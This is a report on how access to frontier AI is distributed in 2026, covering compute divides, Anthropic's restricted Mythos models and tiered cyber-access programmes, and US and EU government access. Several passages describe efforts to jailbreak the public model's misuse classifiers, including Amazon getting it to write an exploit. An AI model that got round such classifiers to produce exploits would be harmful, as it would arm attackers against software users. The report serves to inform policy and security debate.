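These numbers go out of date quickly. In mid-August the median researcher was using just over $600 a day, about five times the usage a $200 plan allows (Fortune, 2026). Usage had quadrupled in roughly two months, which fits the trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson). Willison guessed that an earlier jump, in late July, came when researchers got access to a new model. The heaviest users now use up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Someone who kept that up for a month would use nearly 200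 times what the $200 plan allows.

Much of this computing power goes to running agents side by side. According to OpenAI data summarised by Vaughan (2026), 63.9% of individual Codex customers never had two agents working at once during one week in June, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's own workers. More than a quarter of OpenAI's workers ran five or more. By October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents did more than 45 hours of work a day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

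A long runtime doesn't prove that the work is good, and some of the researchers complained of "AI slop". But they seem to value the agents highly. The Rundown AI reported that in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

OpenAI only needs enough chips to generate its researchers' tokens, but an outside company buying the same number at list prices would pay about $605,000 a year per researcher, several times what most programmers earn.

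### Who has the chips

The $2,400 covers only the agents, not the chips that OpenAI uses to train models and run experiments, which give it a much larger advantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures developers' computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It rates each chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform by the number an H100 can perform (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

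The estimates for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

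The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had, and a separate estimate based on its cloud computing spending nearly matches. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI might be biased in describing a rival. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Faster growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the difference.

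Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five therefore used a little under 40% of the world's working AI chips. The rest ran other companies' models, advertising and recommendation systems, and other workloads.

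Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, at around a quarter of the total, largely because it designs its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and a few others, so the most capable models often run in data centres owned by a competitor. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

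Developers have to divide their chips between customers and research. In 2024 OpenAI gave research the larger share, most of which went to experiments and less to the final training runs of its models. In 2025 it split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers. Anthropic used most of its 2025 computing power for research and training.

If a developer splits its computing power evenly between serving users and its own work, each employee has far more than each user. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's computing power served around a billion users, or less than one H100-equivalent per thousand users. If 5,000 employees had shared the other half, each would have had about 170 H100-equivalents. This comparison is crude, since much of the research goes into models that users later get. But OpenAI decides when and in what form they get them, and users have no say in how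 the chips are used in the meantime.

The developers' share of the world's chips is probably growing too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total. If their computing power kept growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Once the two companies could no longer grow by taking a larger share, keeping up that pace would require an enormous increase in spending on AI chips and data centres, which is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

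### Universities and poorer countries

Researchers were writing about a "compute divide" before ChatGPT. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while the presence of universities ranked 201st to 500th declined. Ahmed and Wahed attributed this shift to unequal access to computing power. They inferred this partly from the text of the papers and did not measure how much computing power each university had, so differences in salaries or data may account for some of the shift.

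*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the research that needs the most computing power, especially research on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Academics were turning instead to open models that companies had already trained. The paper's main concern is that academics who can't build such models may also be less able to check what companies say about them.

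Universities can still train small models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) showed that four chips could reproduce a billion-parameter model in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 chips for three days. That is encouraging for a doctoral student with a good idea about training, but it doesn't help researchers who want to study what large teams of agents can do. Ten academics who each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher would need about $6 million a year at list prices. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

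The divide between countries is wider. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) examined where the largest cloud companies kept the AI chips they rent out. Some countries had chips suited to training models, and others had only chips better suited to running them. Many had none, and the paper calls these "compute deserts".

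A business in a compute desert can still use ChatGPT, since the chips it runs on can be on another continent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects that countries with weak AI industries could become more productive by adopting AI from abroad. But they would keep only a small part of the profits and have little protection if a foreign supplier raised its prices or cut off the service.

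### Why cheaper AI doesn't close the gap at the top

AI of any given quality gets cheaper quickly, which is the best reason to expect the divide to shrink. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of what users pay for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year.

Other estimates suggest that prices have fallen much faster. Epoch AI found that the price of a token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and OpenAI has called a fortyfold fall each year "a reasonable estimate". Much of the difference is probably because the OECD's index covers a whole market, in which many customers pay for something better than the cheapest adequate model.

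The foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle test put the cost of the best result from OpenAI's o3 at about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, in December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had done slightly better for less than $12 a puzzle.

Competition is one cause. By the OECD's count, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Few of their models offer the best performance for their price for more than a few months. Better chips and more efficient models also contribute.

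Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, speeds up the spread of capabilities. Those answers often include the teacher's reasoning, so the student doesn't have to discover a method by trial and error. Developers can distil their own large models into cheaper ones for their customers. They are less willing to let outsiders do the same, and OpenAI forbids Pro subscribers to extract data automatically. A student also tends to be weakest on problems unlike those in its training examples.

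A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens on each task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80% but a job takes ten times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much. The user may get much more for the money, but someone with a fixed budget of $20 a month can't pay for it.

Cheaper tokens also help the people who already use the most. If prices fall tenfold, a subscriber can do ten times as much for $200, and so can a researcher with $50,400, so the researcher still has about 20 times as much computing power. Suppose a score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Someone with *r* times as much as another user then scores *b* × log₁₀(*r*) points more, whatever a token costs. At o3's five points per tenfold increase, a ratio of 20 gives a difference of about seven points. The difference grows if the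 researcher also has a better model, or if usage among the heaviest users keeps doubling every month.

This stops being true once a task becomes easy. Nobody can score above 100%, so falling prices eventually let the subscriber catch up on any fixed test, as has more or less happened with writing a letter to a landlord. For many everyday uses, last year's best AI at a tenth of the price is simply good news. It helps much less where the result depends on being ahead of somebody else. A small company that can afford last year's best model to look for flaws in its software is safer than it was, but it may still lose to an attacker who can run this year's model a thousand times.

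## Why are some models sold only to selected customers?

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, only to organisations it had picked. A small company worried about hackers couldn't buy the best model, however much it was willing to pay.

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which a developer keeps a model's weights private and lets people use the model only through an interface it controls. The developer can then see what users ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, none of which it can do once it has published the weights. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot has this kind of access. In 2026 developers began to give different groups very different access to their best models.

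### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with a programme for using it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, roughly $2 million per organisation if shared evenly, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $125 per million output tokens.

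A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a way of using it. Finding either used to take rare expertise, so some vulnerabilities survived for decades. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

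Anthropic wanted defenders to fix security flaws before attackers had a similar model. By June, Project Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the members could affect more than 100 million people.

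In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had about 200 members by then, or at most one for every thousand organisations and researchers Anthropic thought would need the tools.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

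On 2 June Anthropic also wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it now considered good enough. Glasswing members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5 the same day. Anthropic explained at the launch that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

Fable and Mythos differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model answers instead (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8), and the user gets a notice. Anthropic switches some of the classifiers off for Mythos users. If a member of the public and a Glasswing member both ask for help with a spreadsheet, the same model helps them. If both ask for an exploit, Opus responds to the member of the public, while Mythos responds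 to the Glasswing member. Anthropic tested Fable with the fallback to Opus turned off, and the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.

In Anthropic's early data, classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor measure of how the restrictions affect the people they are aimed at. At first, Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to a fallback, so a biologist might have encountered it many times a day while an accountant never did.

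Public customers' requests go to the same weights as Mythos, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have something close to it. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make them slow and costly. It also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, because some attacks can only be detected across many requests.

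Anthropic has since loosened the public version several times. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.1 then allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and are again one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

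As of December, anyone can use the public models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. Customers may need approval to confirm that an exploit works or to attack a network with its owner's permission, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos through a separate scheme.

Some of the safeguards concern copying or developing AI models rather than hacking or viruses. Fable 5's classifiers also looked for attempts to copy the model through distillation, and Anthropic's accompanying technical report mentions safeguards on developing frontier language models. Anthropic says it worries that distilled copies would spread without safeguards, but restricting copying also protects the company from competitors.

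### How a customer qualifies

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had only relaxed the safeguards on weaker models. The programme now has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit | Two days |
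| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these controls include background checks on staff, and the applicant must also show that it does red-team work, for example with a testing accreditation. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

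Members must also let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. This is awkward for security teams, whose requests may describe weaknesses in their own defences. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that "safety monitoring" now exists alongside "potential government visibility".

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is close to the public version. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports the results of a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks that Anthropic ran at different levels of access. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. An independent researcher can get help with defence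 in about two days, but only approved organisations get the model's full hacking ability.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It gives vetted defenders versions of its models with fewer safeguards to help them hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks. OpenAI gave one of these, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and UK governments' AI testers, and plans to strengthen the safeguards as the models become more capable. The two companies differ more in biology, where OpenAI offers vetted organisations a dedicated life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, while Anthropic removes the biology safeguards from its general model.

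### Scarcity as well as safety

In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that misuse is one of several reasons to restrict a model. If he is right, better safeguards alone would not end the restrictions. He predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective, ending what he called "the Andy Warhol era of AI access".

One reason Leicht gives is distillation. If competitors can use it to copy a model's abilities within about six months, the developer has only that long to earn back the cost of the research. He therefore expected developers to check customers' identities more strictly and to be more careful about which countries they sell to.

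Leicht's other economic reason is the shortage of chips. Every request to a frontier model uses computing power that could have served somebody else. Leicht doubts that falling prices will help, because prices fall for last year's model while the newest one gets more expensive. He also expected the US government to use control over access for its own ends.

In Leicht's forecast, a new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to companies that pass strict checks. Consumers get it a few months later, mostly inside finished products and with too few tokens to make full use of it.

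Some of what Leicht predicted has happened. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until the company had enough computing power. But Leicht's claim that a "Mythos 2" wouldn't be cheaper than Mythos has been wrong so far. Output tokens cost $125 per million for Mythos Preview, $50 for Mythos 5 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. The public also got Fable 5 within a month of his essay, sooner than his account suggested.

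Restricting access can also be profitable. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, selective access lets the two companies keep dangerous abilities away from criminals while making money from them. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and with that much demand a company doesn't need to offer discounts.

But keeping a model from most customers is expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison quotes, says that a frontier model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay uses up some of that time. He also argues that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred companies. If he is right, developers have a strong reason to restrict as little as they can. Splitting one model into Fable and Mythos fits that reasoning, because Anthropic can sell almost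 everything the model does to the whole market and restrict only the rest.

Developers sometimes cut customers off for reasons unrelated to hacking or viruses. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, OpenAI ended the coding company Cursor's API access on 12 November, after SpaceX bought the company. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract, but SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing developer, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the rivalry mattered.

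### Did defenders use their head start?

The head start could help defenders only if Mythos was better than what attackers could already get and defenders fixed the flaws it found before attackers caught up.

To test the claim that Mythos was better at hacking, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

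In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated Mythos's lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 because some testers used an early version of Mythos and both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

The index mostly measures how well a model writes exploits, and the evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising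 a flaw is probably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

This is a better argument for keeping Mythos from the public than for giving it to a chosen few. Attackers would have gained most from its skill at writing exploits, which was new. Defenders mainly needed to find flaws, and those outside Glasswing could already do much of that with public models. The one benefit they missed was having fewer false alarms to check, because Mythos can often show that a flaw is real by exploiting it.

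Few of the flaws have been fixed, at least in open-source software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found there, which Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has been checking. By 2 November, Anthropic reported 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. It had marked 217 as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the valid flaws reported to them. Most of the other ledger entries were duplicates.

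Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. If that explains the duplicates, it is worrying, because an attacker could have been the one to find those flaws.

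The ledger makes the programme look worse than it was, for several reasons:

- It covers only open-source software. Fixes that Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products don't appear in it, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out.
- It seems to be incomplete. In September it listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's own dashboard claimed 421, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.
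- More than half of the 4,866 unfixed reports entered it after that September count, so some maintainers may have had only a few weeks to respond.

The companies in the programme did more than the ledger shows, but it is hard to say how much more. Anthropic says that members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. As Todd notes, that figure comes from a survey of some members, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many they had fixed. Anthropic also reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft struggled to keep up, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026).

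There are too few people to check the findings. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had managed to review about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service it launched that month lets maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, request scans and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 that were public, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting assessment.

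Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Garrity traces to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the count would be roughly the same if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time, or if attackers already had more ways in than they needed. About 1% of all AI-discovered vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 had been exploited, much the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general, so the low count is weak evidence either way. Anthropic conceded in its October announcement of its "Cyber Mission" that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced the risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

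### Choosing winners

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that they now also compete on access to models, and that two AI developers decide who gets it. The advantage can be large. Palo Alto Networks, one of Glasswing's launch partners, told Epoch AI's readers that frontier models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of test attacks in under three weeks, though it gave no information about its competitors.

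Anthropic has responded by widening access without giving customers the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people prompt a model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can't easily use the model for an attack. In August the company therefore began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products, and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. The October tiers let firms apply under published criteria instead of waiting for an invitation.

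That is an improvement, but new firms are still at a disadvantage. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm less than a year old needs something like a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Security firms also can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt Mythos themselves.

Anthropic also competes with some of these firms. It sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which ran on Mythos 5 from the day of the August announcement, when the model was still "coming soon" to partners' tools. A security firm may now have to ask a competitor for the model it needs, on terms the competitor can change. Anthropic shares the decision only in the Specialized tier, where it reviews each applicant together with the US government.

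## What do governments get first, and which countries are left out?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the US government use their strongest models before anyone else outside the company. The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). By the end of June the government had forced one frontier model off the market and persuaded a second developer to delay releasing another to the public.

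### Thirty days for Washington

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secrets. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government up to 30 days with it before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. This period ends when the first outside partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. Fortune (2026) instead described it as 30 days before a broader release.

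The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share the flaws they find and decide which to fix first.

Taking part is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them, but the government kept whatever powers it had under other laws and used one of them ten days later.

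### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using them, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans weren't barred, but the directive took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

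Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak of Fable. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), described Lutnick's stated fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts are probably right, since Lutnick named the kind of danger his legal powers cover but not the evidence for it.

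The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Officials said Anthropic hadn't taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. If the result is right, a foreign intelligence service could already get everything Amazon uncovered from a Chinese model.

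The shutdown affected different groups in different ways:

| Group | During the controls | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers, American or foreign | Older Claude models only | Fable 5 from 1 July |
| About 100 US companies and agencies | Permission to use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Mythos 5 |
| Some early members of Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview throughout | Depended on the member |
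| Anthropic's foreign employees | Neither new model until 26 June, then Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Anthropic's American employees | Outside the scope of the directive | Both models |

The third row comes from a Bloomberg report, which The Next Web summarised in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The US government was among the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, so it may have had a stronger model during the shutdown than any ordinary American customer.

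The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable's customers were without it for almost 19. Lutnick's first and second letters were dated 12 and 26 June, two weeks apart, although the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the gap as one week. The second letter allowed Mythos 5 only for a list of approved organisations, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models.

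In return for the lifting of export controls, Anthropic had to agree to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its models and safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. It had already worked with the government for ten weeks, so it might have promised some of this anyway.

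Anthropic restored public access with a newly trained classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The third letter also lifted the legal requirement for permission on Mythos 5, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's other members, including the foreign ones, so in practice they still needed permission.

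Mayer Brown considers the directive's legal basis new in two respects. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet doesn't count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department the power to control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but because the government withdrew the directive so soon, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

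### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's next model, GPT-5.6, with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations, which it did not name (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Everyone else got access on 9 July.

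OpenAI received no legal order, but wrote that it had limited the launch at the government's request and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". When the press reported that the administration had cleared the wider release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official may be right about the law, but few companies would have refused the request in OpenAI's position, when a letter from the same cabinet secretary had taken its main competitor's best products off the market.

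The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 and the 19-day interruption to Fable 5 did most users little harm. Companies abroad had more reason to worry, having learned that they could lose a tool overnight for reasons the US government need not explain. Security staff were affected soonest. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that researchers and executives from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom signed an open letter calling the ban "dangerous" because it took a defensive tool away from people who were already using it.

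### Five months in Europe's queue

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, helps member states protect their networks. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, US agencies and the UK's AI Security Institute had access, but ENISA didn't. Politico asked eight national agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI said it was in talks with Anthropic, The Decoder reported. The BSI hadn't been able to test the model.

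In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, asking that ENISA get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading the company's talks in Europe, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

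On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA into Project Glasswing. ENISA had only an offer at that point, although many accounts date its admission to June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one question was how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. Corporate security teams also worry about what their requests reveal.

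The export controls came next, followed by two more months of talks. The Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That was 156 days after Anthropic's first announcement and 101 days after the Bloomberg report. The controls were in force for only 18 of those 101 days, so the US government can't have directly caused most of the delay, although Anthropic's coordination with it over foreign partners may have added to the wait.

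ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may use Mythos 5 only for defence. It didn't get Mythos 5.1, which was already out, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider told Techzine that the British institute didn't get 5.1 either, so even a close ally with early access to one version doesn't always get the next.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much more quickly than Anthropic did. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Part of the difference in speed is due to the products, since Astra was going on general sale and Mythos 5 never did.

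Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement. The EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, but the AI Office enforces them, not ENISA. The Next Web still treats ENISA's access as an early test of the Act. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers made Anthropic more willing to agree. The Commission and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, are now building a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of 2026.

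NATO has also joined Glasswing, according to Techzine. Little is public about access beyond the United States, Britain, the EU and NATO. Anthropic hasn't published a full list of the organisations in its June expansion, which covered more than 15 countries. Most of the world's 190 or so countries probably had no member, public or private. Among the outsiders, ENISA was fortunate to have 27 governments, a large market and a new law to bargain with, none of which a cybersecurity agency in Kenya or Peru would have had.

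### What governments use themselves

Governments built GPS and the early internet, but they mostly buy access to frontier AI from companies. In mid-2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. The company says they interpret intelligence documents better than its ordinary models and are less likely to refuse work on classified material. So, like Mythos, these models differ from the public ones mainly in what the developer permits. There is no public evidence that any government has a general-purpose model more capable than the companies' best internal models.

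Intelligence agencies and armies also use the models in ways that customers don't see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions reports that US forces used AI models in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

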